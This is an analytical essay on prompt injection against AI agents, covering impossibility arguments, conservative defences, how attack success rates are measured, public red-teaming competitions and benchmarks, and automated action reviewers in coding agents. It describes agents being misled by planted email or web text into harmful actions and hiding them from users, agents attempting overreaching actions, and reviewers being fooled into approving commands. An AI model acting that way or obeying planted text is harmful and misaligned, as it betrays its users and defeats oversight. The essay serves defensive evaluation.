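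Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested whether such attacks are easy to find. An automated attacker revised its emails up to 15 times in each of three runs per scenario. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios against an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. This is worrying evidence about that model, but it isn't an instance of the theorem. The users hadn't authorised the assistant to send anything, so the right response was always to send nothing, whatever the email claimed. An assistant that accepted authorisation only from its user would have made no mistakes. The researchers had also told the assistant not to ask the user before sending, which ruled out the most obvious check.

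Accounts of these two papers often omit the conditions. *The Prompt Injection Impossibility* (2026), a blog article about Codex, presents both as formal proofs that injection "cannot be fully solved". In *The Prompt Injection Problem*, manveerc cites a different theorem, published by Karpowicz in June 2025, as making manipulation a mathematical certainty. That theorem concerns whether a model can guarantee both truthfulness and a property called semantic conservation. Truthfulness is separate from resistance to injection, since an assistant can follow an injected instruction to forward a user's mail to a stranger without saying anything false.

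### Undecidable questions and safe answers

Another argument for impossibility uses the halting problem. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in LLM agents, notes that an agent with memory and tools can in principle carry out any computation. Predicting whether it will take a particular sensitive action on an arbitrary input is then as hard as the halting problem. *SoK* concludes that nobody can quantify the risk in advance.

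The conclusion is too strong. A question is undecidable if no procedure answers it correctly in every case, but a procedure can still avoid all the dangerous mistakes if it may also reject some harmless cases. Programmers rely on this when they use a type checker, a tool that looks for mismatched data in a program before it runs, such as an attempt to add a number to a word. If a program would attempt this only under a condition that never holds, it would run without error. A typical type checker rejects it anyway, because it doesn't try to work out whether the condition can hold. Programmers lose a few correct programs this way, but they get a guarantee that the programs that pass are free of the mismatches the checker looks for.

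An agent's developer can make the same tradeoff. The developer doesn't have to predict whether the mail assistant will try to delete the mailbox if the assistant has no deletion tool, or if ordinary software checks each call as the model makes it. CaMeL is conservative in this way because its policies can block harmless messages as well as harmful ones.

Glukhov and colleagues suggest another conservative design in the same paper as their impossibility results. The provider writes a fixed list of templates, such as one for a meeting request with slots for the sender, date, time and topic. A model chooses the template that best fits an incoming email, and the slots hold the details separately. Because the list is short, the provider can check in advance what each template would cause other models or tools to do. The researchers admit that this makes the assistant less useful, because many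 safe messages won't fit any template.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (November 2026) formally proves that a conservative design works. It compares an agent with a reference version that carries out the same plan without being misled. Its "fence theorem" applies when software permanently removes every tool an injection could use as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. Under this rule, every plan is secure relative to the reference version, so planted text can't make the agent leak more than that version would. The proof assumes that each injection consists of a single tool call and that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance.

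A follow-up, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), extends the theorem from leaks to integrity, which is protection against unauthorised changes. It also explains why the fence must come before the agent first reads untrusted content. Its cases include a fix for EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email.

With such a fence, the mail assistant could open the supplier's email and summarise it, but it could no longer book a call or send a reply in that session. The user would have to do that or start a new session with a fresh request. This would make the assistant less useful, and some people would find it barely worth having. But undecidability does not prevent a developer from accepting that limitation.

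### Which of the three claims the proofs support

Claim (1), that no language model can be immune to every injection, is false if read literally, because a model that ignores everything strangers write is immune. The claim is plausible if limited to models that let such text affect their actions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem supports this narrower version wherever a legitimate action depends on a statement the model can't check. Wolf and colleagues' theorem makes it more plausible for models that retain some tendency to obey strangers, though nobody has shown that the theorem's assumptions carry over to prompt injection. The 2026 proof applies only to models with shared embeddings. None of these results rules out a model that is fooled only when a careful person with the same information would be too.

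The theorems don't support claim (2), that no training or checking can make successful injections rare enough for serious use, because they don't establish how often attacks succeed in practice. If one in 1,000 of the mail assistant's useful actions depends on a claim it can't check, always refusing those actions stops every attack of that kind and loses 0.1% of its useful actions. If half of its useful actions depend on such claims, the same policy makes it a poor assistant. The theorem holds in both cases, so only measurement can show which is closer to the truth.

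The proofs count against claim (3), that no useful system containing a language model can be secured. The fence theorem describes a system with a worst-case guarantee against a defined kind of attack, and an assistant that can do nothing after reading mail except summarise it is still useful to some people. Claim (3) does hold if the assistant must act on every legitimate request, including those that rest on statements nobody can verify, and refuse every fraudulent one. No system can do that, with or without a language model. If this is what Schneier means by "the general case", he is right.

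## How attack success rates are measured and why they differ so much

Judging whether attacks can become rare enough for serious use requires measurement, but the published rates are easy to misread. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* describes a public competition in which people attacked 50 agents from 10 AI companies on a platform run by Gray Swan. The attackers had a 100% success rate, which presumably means that they eventually broke every agent, but they caused violations in only 4% of individual chats.

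An attack success rate means little without the details of the test. It depends on what the tester counts as a success, how many attempts the attacker gets, whether the attacks are fixed or adaptive, whether the agent works with code, tools, a browser or a whole screen, and which safeguards are on. It also matters whether the agent can still complete its normal tasks.

### What counts as a success

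Suppose a tester plants text in a supplier's email to make an email assistant forward a contract. The tester could count a success when the assistant tries to forward the contract, when the message is sent, or only when it is sent and the assistant doesn't tell the user. Each definition is stricter than the one before, so the same runs can produce three different success rates.

The success rate also depends on which injections the tester counts. A browsing agent may never open the page that contains the planted text. In its browser test for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic divided the number of successful attacks by the number of injections the model had viewed. Dividing by all the planted injections would have made models that happened to miss the page look more resistant.

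Grading errors can also distort attack success rates. In November 2025, Anthropic used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to decide which browser attacks had worked, and acknowledged that the model might count failed attacks as successes. By February 2026, a program in each test environment was checking the outcome instead.

Safeguards can change an attack success rate more than switching to a new model does. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in its Chrome extension, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with an older set of safeguards and 1.4% with an improved set. Any of these figures could be reported as the rate for Opus 4.5 in a browser.

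An attack success rate also doesn't measure whether an agent is useful, so an assistant that deleted every email unread would score 0%. Researchers therefore also report how many tasks the agent completes, as in the evaluation of CaMeL, or how often a safeguard raises a false alarm. In Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 4.6, for example, attacks succeeded in 1 of 389 scenarios with the previous safeguards and in 3 of 389 with updated ones, a difference that could easily be chance. But the updated safeguards raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real use.

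### How repeated attempts add up

An attacker who fails with one email can send another. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are also independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

This formula can be tested against the Gray Swan benchmark results that Anthropic published when it released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Willison (2025) transcribed the company's chart of these results in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. The table compares the rates reported for these models, all of them now old, with those the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

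| Model | One attempt, reported | Ten attempts, predicted | Ten attempts, reported | 100 attempts, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 53% | 41.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 58% | 51.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 74% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 74% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

For 100 attempts, the formula predicts an attack success rate of at least 99% for every model. Its predictions are a little too high at ten attempts and much too high at 100, because the attempts weren't independent. Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Attacks on the easy ones succeed early, so further attempts on them don't raise the rate, and attempts on the hard ones keep failing.

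A crude model with two kinds of scenario shows how large this effect can be. Suppose attacks on Opus 4.5 never work in 37% of scenarios and work 7.5% of the time in the other 63%. The average chance of at least one success is then 0.63 × 7.5%, or 4.7%, for one attempt, 0.63 × (1 − 0.925^10), or 34%, for ten attempts, and 63% for 100. These are within about half a percentage point of the three reported figures. Other mixtures would fit too, and a better attacker might have broken more of the scenarios, so the match doesn't prove that 37% of them were safe.

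Attempts on the same scenario can also resemble one another. If many attacks in a pool use the same few tricks, a model that resists one will probably resist its near-copies. An adaptive attacker can partly avoid this by learning from failures, but the formula can still be far off. Against Opus 4.5 in a coding test, Shade succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and in 10% of scenarios within 200 attempts, where the formula predicts about 45%.

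The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, thought a 4.7% chance for one attempt wasn't too bad, but warned that with repeated attempts "eventually one of them will work". The figures only partly support this. An attacker who could try any of the scenarios would soon have succeeded in at least one, but in 37% of them 100 attempts weren't enough.

The 63% figure also probably doesn't describe indirect injection alone. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 has one chart for indirect attacks and another that adds direct injections and jailbreaks, which raised the rates for every model. In February 2026, after correcting errors in the benchmark's grading, Anthropic reported a 16.5% success rate for indirect attacks on Opus 4.5 within 100 attempts. Press reports such as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gave the 63% figure without this distinction. The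 point about repeated attempts still holds, but 63% is the wrong figure for judging how the model handles an email from a stranger.

The most extreme case of uneven difficulty comes from July 2026. Shade made 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios in which Claude Opus 5 controlled a computer through its screen. Anthropic reported that 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, which is about 15 out of 2,800, and that all of them were in one scenario. If each attempt had independently had a 0.54% chance of success, about nine of the 14 scenarios would have had at least one successful attack. In the one scenario that did, attacks succeeded about 7.5% of the time. The average therefore greatly understates the risk for agents in similar scenarios and probably overstates it for others.

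Counting attempts and counting scenarios can lead to opposite conclusions. When Anthropic switched on its prompt injection probes for Claude Mythos 5 in a coding test, the share of attempts that succeeded fell slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Both changes may be noise.

Not all companies publish the figures needed to compare attack success rates. Of the developers that VentureBeat compared after the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, only Anthropic showed how the attack success rate grew with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5.

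### Code, tools and screens

Claude Opus 4.6 is the usual example of how much an agent's kind of work, often called its surface, can affect attack success rates. Anthropic released the model in February 2026 and has since replaced it several times. The table shows its results with reasoning turned on. The last column is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded.

| Test | One attempt | Within 200 attempts |
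|---|---|---|
| Coding, no safeguards | 0% | 0% |
| Screen control, earlier attacker, no safeguards | 0% | 0% |
| Screen control, stronger attacker, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Screen control, stronger attacker, with safeguards | 9.7% | 57.1% |

The first and third rows differ in both the test environment and the attacker, though VentureBeat described the change as moving "that same attack" from a coding environment to a screen. Anthropic had Gray Swan supply a stronger version of Shade because Opus 4.5 had already held out against the earlier one in the screen test. Opus 4.6 held out against the earlier version in both the coding and screen tests.

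The surface may have mattered too. With reasoning off, the earlier attacker still failed in every coding scenario but broke 7.14% of the screen scenarios. That is probably one scenario, since all the percentages for this test fit a set of 14, the number Anthropic used in July. The 78.6% would then be 11 scenarios and the 57.1% eight. In a set that small, one scenario moves the result by about 7 percentage points, which can produce odd results. In November 2025, for example, Shade broke more of the screen scenarios against Sonnet 4.5 with safeguards (92.9%) than without them (85.7%).

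Turning on reasoning can also change the rate, and it doesn't always help. On Gray Swan's older benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded within 100 attempts in 21.7% of cases with reasoning on and 14.8% with it off. Anthropic's other injection tests didn't show this pattern, and the company couldn't investigate because Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

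Comparisons between surfaces and models would be fairer if the same attackers targeted all of them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the largest attempt at this, a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan ran the competition, working with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the British and American government AI institutes.

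The competition had 464 participants, who made 271,588 attempts on 13 models from nine developers. They submitted 67,634 of these for judging, usually after seeing how the agent had responded, and 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2% of all attempts, or 12.8% of those submitted. The researchers calculate their rates over all attempts. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 used agents that call tools, 15 used coding agents and 8 used agents that control a screen. The main results exclude four scenarios from a trial round.

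In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. For example, an email assistant had to mark a message about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary of urgent mail. A program checked the agent's actions, and a language model judged the reply. Earlier benchmarks had mostly ignored concealment, which matters because a user who notices an attack may still be able to limit the damage.

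Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Which company developed a model was a better predictor of its resistance than its score on a standard measure of scientific knowledge and reasoning, which was only weakly related to resistance, and that relation could have been chance.

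The concealment condition lowers these rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action on about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the condition in about 53% of those cases, which gives its 8.5% success rate. Opus 4.5 met the condition in only 23.7% of such cases, so its 0.5% success rate implies that it took the harmful action on roughly 2% of attempts. The higher figure is more relevant to a user whose money has been sent to a stranger, because the money is gone whether or not the reply conceals the transfer.

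Attack success rates differed less between surfaces than the Opus 4.6 results might suggest. Across all models, attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time with tool calls, 3.13% with screen control and 2.51% with code. But Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2% against 8.9%) and Opus 4.5 (1.1% against 0.6%) were both more vulnerable with screen control than with tool calls. The lower rate for coding agents may not be due to coding itself, because the researchers based those scenarios on records of real coding sessions, which may have looked more like the models' safety training than the simulated tools did.

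Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, stresses that successes kept coming at a roughly constant rate. This is a concern for anyone who hopes that attackers will run out of ideas, but it doesn't show that attackers would eventually have broken every scenario. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so someone who had found a working attack could reword it and score again. The total could therefore keep rising even if most successes came from the same few scenarios.

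Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single exchange, but the rates are better read as the results of one group of people under generous rules. The attackers could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to cause, and the organisers had asked companies to switch off any extra filters. However, the concealment condition lowered the rates, and a well-trained automated attacker would probably have been more effective than most participants.

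Anthropic proposed the competition and its models did best in it, which may suggest bias. However, participants saw only anonymous model names, shuffled for each person, and most models faced a similar number of attackers.

### How attacks carried over between models

After the competition, the researchers selected 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine for each pairing of model and scenario, and tried them on all 13 models and two others. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B, 51% against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% against Opus 4.5. They succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't been in the competition.

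These rates are much higher than those in the competition because every attack had already worked at least once. The models also ranked differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro had by far the highest attack success rate in the competition, but two other models had higher rates here. Some attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model they had worked against before, so a single run doesn't reliably show whether an attack works.

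Attacks transferred between models mostly in one direction. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on the most resistant models exploit more basic weaknesses in how language models follow instructions. Another possible explanation is that only very good attacks beat Opus 4.5, and those attacks work on most models. With 44 attacks, it is hard to tell which explanation is right. In either case, using models from several companies offers less protection than it seems to, because an attacker who can beat the strongest model can often beat the others with the same text.

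### Fixed attack sets and adaptive attackers

Competitions also supply the attacks for fixed benchmarks, which replay the same set against every model. Gray Swan's older benchmark, Agent Red Teaming (ART), is the source of the 63% figure. Its attacks came from an earlier competition, with preference given to those that worked on several models. By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting ART scores because Claude models had been at or near the best possible result for several releases, so the scores no longer showed differences between them.

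The Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark replaced the Arena and was modeled on it. Recent Claude models have had the lowest published attack success rates on this benchmark. Its attacks come from participants who worked on a new set of scenarios. Unlike ART, it includes screen control, and it shows differences between models after 15 attempts, whereas ART needed up to 100.

A fixed set of attacks is easy to run and tests every model in the same way, but the attacks can't adapt to the defence. If a filter blocks a particular phrase, a person would try another, but the benchmark still contains the blocked one. Developers can also train on old attacks or similar ones, and the attacks may have been weak in the first place, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues concluded about AgentDojo.

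The Arena shows that testing with a fixed set of attacks can greatly understate a model's vulnerability. The selected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.5, yet participants who could revise their attacks broke the same model in 13 of 37 scenarios. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) is the best-known demonstration of this problem for defences. As Dziemian and colleagues summarise it, adaptive attacks easily got past defences with reported attack success rates of 0%.

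A fixed set of attacks can also be biased against a model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the models participants targeted when they wrote attacks for the new benchmark, so the set contains attacks tailored to it. Anthropic says Gemini's result isn't directly comparable with the others for this reason. Choosing attacks that work on many models reduces this bias, but the benchmark then tends to miss weaknesses that only one model has.

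Many tests fall between fixed and adaptive. In Anthropic's July coding test, Shade had trained on the same scenarios with earlier models before it attacked the new models. In the screen test, it had trained directly on the test cases. The attack success rates against Opus 5 were nearly the same, 0.56% in the coding test and 0.54% in the screen test, but Shade had prepared differently for each, so the similar rates don't show that the two surfaces were equally safe.

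Adaptive tests better indicate what a determined attacker can do, but their results depend on the attacker used, as the September figures for Opus 5 showed. In November 2025, Shade made 200 attempts on each screen scenario against Opus 4.5, with reasoning on and no safeguards, and every attempt failed. Three months later, the stronger version of Shade, tested against the same model, succeeded 28.0% of the time with a single attempt and succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of the scenarios.

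## Attack success rates under manual, automatic and unrestricted permission modes

An agent's permission mode also affects its attack success rate, because the mode determines whether a misled agent's actions are checked before it takes them. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which published several comparisons in August 2026 when it announced that auto mode would become Claude Code's default. Some of these comparisons included manual mode, but the only one that used injection attacks did not.

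### Who reviews an action in each mode

| Mode | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The user reviews most edits, commands and network requests | The user reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| Automatic | A classifier reviews actions that no rule has already allowed | A second agent reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| Unrestricted | Nobody, apart from a few exceptions | Nobody, and there is no sandbox |

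Codex relies on its sandbox. Under the usual settings, the agent can edit files and run commands in one folder without asking, but it needs permission to do more, such as reach the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic mode in which the only change is that a reviewing agent, rather than a person, answers these requests. It gives an illustrative breakdown from OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. In manual mode, a person would have had to answer all 720 requests. According to OpenAI's Codex documentation, Full Access removes both the sandbox and the reviewer.

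In Claude Code the sandbox is a separate setting, and auto mode depends mainly on a classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review, since the user can inspect the edits later. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, which makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it decides to block an action, it checks the action again, this time reasoning through it.

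The second look prevents most false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. In Anthropic's March tests, the share of ordinary actions blocked fell from 8.5% to 0.4% with the second look. The share of dangerous actions missed rose from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 overreaching actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action.

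The two companies give their reviewers different information. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's explanations. Text planted in an email therefore never reaches the classifier directly, and a misled agent can't persuade it to approve an action. In the case of the mail assistant described earlier, the classifier would receive the user's request for a summary and the proposed calendar booking, which might be enough to detect the mismatch. But it couldn't check whether a detail in a tool call came from a reliable source. OpenAI's reviewer receives tool outputs, so it has more context but is also exposed to planted text. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that human and automated testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

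Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. According to Anthropic's current documentation, recent versions start in auto mode on every plan. On 22 October, the company announced that most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans would also default to auto mode the next week. Codex still sends approval requests to the user by default.

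Many people had already stopped reviewing every action. Anthropic found in June that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in unrestricted mode. About 48% of active terminal users had also created rules that let the agent run any or, in practice, almost any shell command without asking. Auto mode sets these rules aside so that the commands still reach the classifier.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

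For Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran its 72 held-out scenarios in the automatic and unrestricted modes of both agents, using the versions available on 17 July. In real use, a successful attack would have done something irreversible, such as stealing sensitive data, committing financial fraud or phishing for login details. The attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and not against any of the models tested.

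Both agents used the same browser integration, a thin layer that Trajectory Labs built over ordinary Chrome functions. This made the comparison fairer, but it left out any safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. The Claude models ran at high reasoning effort and GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum. Each model was tested on each scenario ten times in each mode, for 720 attempts per mode. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Anthropic published, assuming that its average for unrestricted mode covers the same three Claude models.

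| Agent and models | Mode | Successful attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Unrestricted | 2 of 2,160 | 0.09% |
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0 of 2,160 | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |

For Claude, the modes differed by two successful attacks. If auto mode had no effect and two of the 4,320 attempts would succeed regardless, the chance of both falling in the unrestricted half would be about one in four. So the test provides almost no evidence that auto mode helped. It isn't evidence against auto mode either, because the models resisted so well on their own that the safeguards had almost no attacks left to stop.

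In Codex, Auto-review had about 70% fewer successful attacks than Full Access, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Even if all ten attempts on a scenario always had the same result, the figures would correspond to attacks succeeding in roughly 4 scenarios under Auto-review and 14 under Full Access, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But Full Access removes the sandbox that Auto-review keeps, so the sandbox may account for some of the improvement.

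Some of the 42 successful attacks that make up the remaining 5.83% may never have reached the reviewer, because Auto-review doesn't check actions that the agent's settings already allow. This could help explain why the rate is higher than OpenAI's synthetic tests would suggest. Trębacz and colleagues reported in April that the reviewer refused 99.3% of injected actions in those tests, but that figure measures only how well it judges the actions it receives. It also covers only three kinds of attack: running remote code, stealing secrets and uploading data. With destructive deletions and data tampering included, it falls to 90.2%, though the researchers say most of the extra misses weren't serious. Sol did worse on tasks that required using a browser through screenshots than on tasks where tools returned text, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of Sol's failures involved unreviewed actions.

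In this test, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of mode. Attacks on Sol with Auto-review succeeded about 60 times as often as attacks on the Claude models with no checks. That ratio is imprecise because only two attacks on Claude succeeded. The size of Sol's disadvantage may also be specific to these attacks, since its 19.03% attack success rate is about five times the 3.77% that TechRepublic reports for the same model on OpenAI's own indirect injection tests. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new version could change the results.

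More than 100 of the attacks worked on Sol, a leading model, so they weren't weak. But they may have been a poor test of newer Claude models. Anthropic had presumably been working on the weaknesses of Opus 4.7, and fixes for those weaknesses would stop the attacks that exploited them without protecting newer models from a new kind of attack.

Trajectory Labs doesn't appear to have published its own report, so the public account of the test comes from its client, Anthropic. Anthropic's article doesn't include the individual scenarios. It also omits the attack success rate against Opus 4.7, which would have been a useful measure of how strong the attacks were.

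### What zero successes in 720 attempts can rule out

A result of zero doesn't mean that the underlying rate is zero. The usual way to express the uncertainty is to find the highest rate that could still plausibly have produced no successes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of no successes in 720 is (1 − p)^720. Setting this equal to 5% gives

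p = 1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.42%

In auto mode, all 720 attacks on each Claude model failed, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.42% on each model's true attack success rate. If the true rate were higher, 720 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The bound is more than four times the 0.09% average measured in unrestricted mode.

The attempts weren't really independent, however, because each scenario supplied ten of them. In the extreme case where all ten always come out the same way, the other nine add no information and the test has only 72 independent observations. The same calculation then gives

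p = 1 − 0.05^(1/72) ≈ 4.1%

The right figure lies between 0.42% and 4.1%, depending on how much scenarios differ from one another. They can differ a great deal. In the screen-control tests, one of 14 scenarios accounted for every successful attack on Opus 5. If one in 50 situations that Claude Code users meet were similarly vulnerable, a set of 72 scenarios would have about a 23% chance of including none of them, and in that case no number of repeated attempts would reveal the problem.

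Combining the three Claude models gives 2,160 attempts without a success, which would lower the first bound to 0.14%. Combining them barely lowers the second, because all three models faced the same 72 scenarios. Testers would need about 300 scenarios without a success to lower it to 1%.

Both bounds also depend on the scenarios being a fair sample of the attacks that matter. The scenarios don't cover attacks designed for auto mode itself. In late August, the security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that such attacks succeeded in 60% to 80% of attempts, in small samples.

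### The 129 browser scenarios

Anthropic's own browser test from July is better evidence that auto mode helps, because without safeguards the models failed often enough to leave room for improvement. Anthropic chose the 129 scenarios so that the model would always view the planted attack. The attacks came from professional testers, and each scenario ran ten times. The table gives Anthropic's results with reasoning turned on.

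| Model | No safeguards | Scenarios broken | Auto mode | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

For Opus 5, 11 scenarios were vulnerable without safeguards but not in auto mode, and none were vulnerable only in auto mode. If the safeguards made no difference, a scenario vulnerable in only one condition would be equally likely to be vulnerable in either, and the chance of all 11 being vulnerable only without safeguards would be about 1 in 2,000. For Opus 4.8, successful attempts fell from about 406 to one. Opus 4.8 in auto mode did better than Sonnet 5 without safeguards, so the safeguards more than made up for using a weaker model.

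The models ran in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, where auto mode combines the injection probes with the action classifier. The "no safeguards" runs used neither. Anthropic notes that Cowork never runs this way for customers, because the probes are always on, even outside auto mode. The fall from 3.70% to zero is therefore the combined effect of both safeguards, and a Cowork user who turned on auto mode would gain less.

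These results don't show how much less, because Anthropic didn't report results for the probes alone. In its July coding test, the probes alone left about 30% of the successful attacks on Opus 4.8. If they did no better in the browser, the classifier must have stopped nearly all the attacks they missed, but the two tests used different attacks and tasks, so the coding result may not apply.

Some press coverage went further than the figures justify. The Decoder headlined its article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, although the text explains that the attack success rate is zero only with auto mode on. Even then, if each of the 129 scenarios counts as one trial, the upper bound on the true rate is 2.3%. The test used more scenarios than Trajectory Labs' but was less independent, since Anthropic designed and ran it.

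### How often people stop a dangerous command

Neither of these tests included manual mode. Anthropic wrote that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure, but its evidence about manual review comes from studies of dangerous actions in general. Willison distinguishes agents that do damage by accident from agents that somebody has hijacked. He worries more about hijacking, but the comparisons with manual review mostly concern accidents.

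In the main study, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

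Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode had allowed. Both stopped another 137, and neither stopped the remaining 110. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands that were hard for the classifier to catch seem to have been hard for people too. Adding these testers as a second check behind auto mode would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

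Fatigue made the testers less likely to refuse dangerous commands. They refused about 17% of those that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed about the same however long the session lasted.

These figures measure how often reviewers let a dangerous command through, not how often injections succeed. An attacker first has to mislead the model into proposing a harmful action, and the study skipped that step by showing every tester a dangerous command. If an attack got a model to propose a harmful command on 1% of attempts, and reviewers recognised such commands as often as they did in the study, attacks would succeed 0.86% of the time with reviewers like these testers and 0.11% of the time in auto mode. Both rates would be far lower with a model that is fooled far less often. The 11% of commands that auto mode let through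 is therefore compatible with the absence of successful attacks in the Trajectory Labs test.

The comparison might also come out differently with real injections. The commands in the study were clearly dangerous, but an attacker has an incentive to choose an action that looks routine. Such actions would be harder for both the classifier and people to catch, and the study can't show whether the classifier's accuracy or people's would fall more. A developer who knows the project may notice that a harmless-looking command makes no sense there, but the testers worked on unfamiliar code in an environment set up for the study.

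The testers also had little to lose. The files weren't theirs, and someone paid by a vendor to complete coding tasks may reasonably assume that nothing in a test environment can do real damage. People protecting their own work might refuse more often. But the testers knew someone was watching, which usually makes people more careful.

Anthropic supports its argument with figures from real use, where people approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most prompts are for safe commands. A high approval rate is also compatible with careful review, and OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of requests. A better indication is that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People evidently object when they have something substantial to read, so the low rejection rate for single commands may be partly due to the number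 and wording of the prompts.

The study is good evidence that a typical person clicking through prompts catches few dangerous commands, but it is much weaker evidence about someone who reads each prompt. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for a user who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

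### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026, which avoids the artificial setting. Its safety pipeline had flagged these sessions for review, and they came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

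Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, which makes the two modes hard to compare. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful, and the pipeline flagged all 63 in both. If it flagged 1,000 sessions in total in manual mode and 2,625 in auto mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. The modes would be equally safe, and the whole gap would come from extra false alarms in auto mode. If the pipeline instead flags fewer harmless sessions in auto mode, the bias could make auto mode look more harmful than it is relative to manual mode. Anthropic could largely settle this by publishing how many sessions each mode had and how many of them the pipeline flagged.

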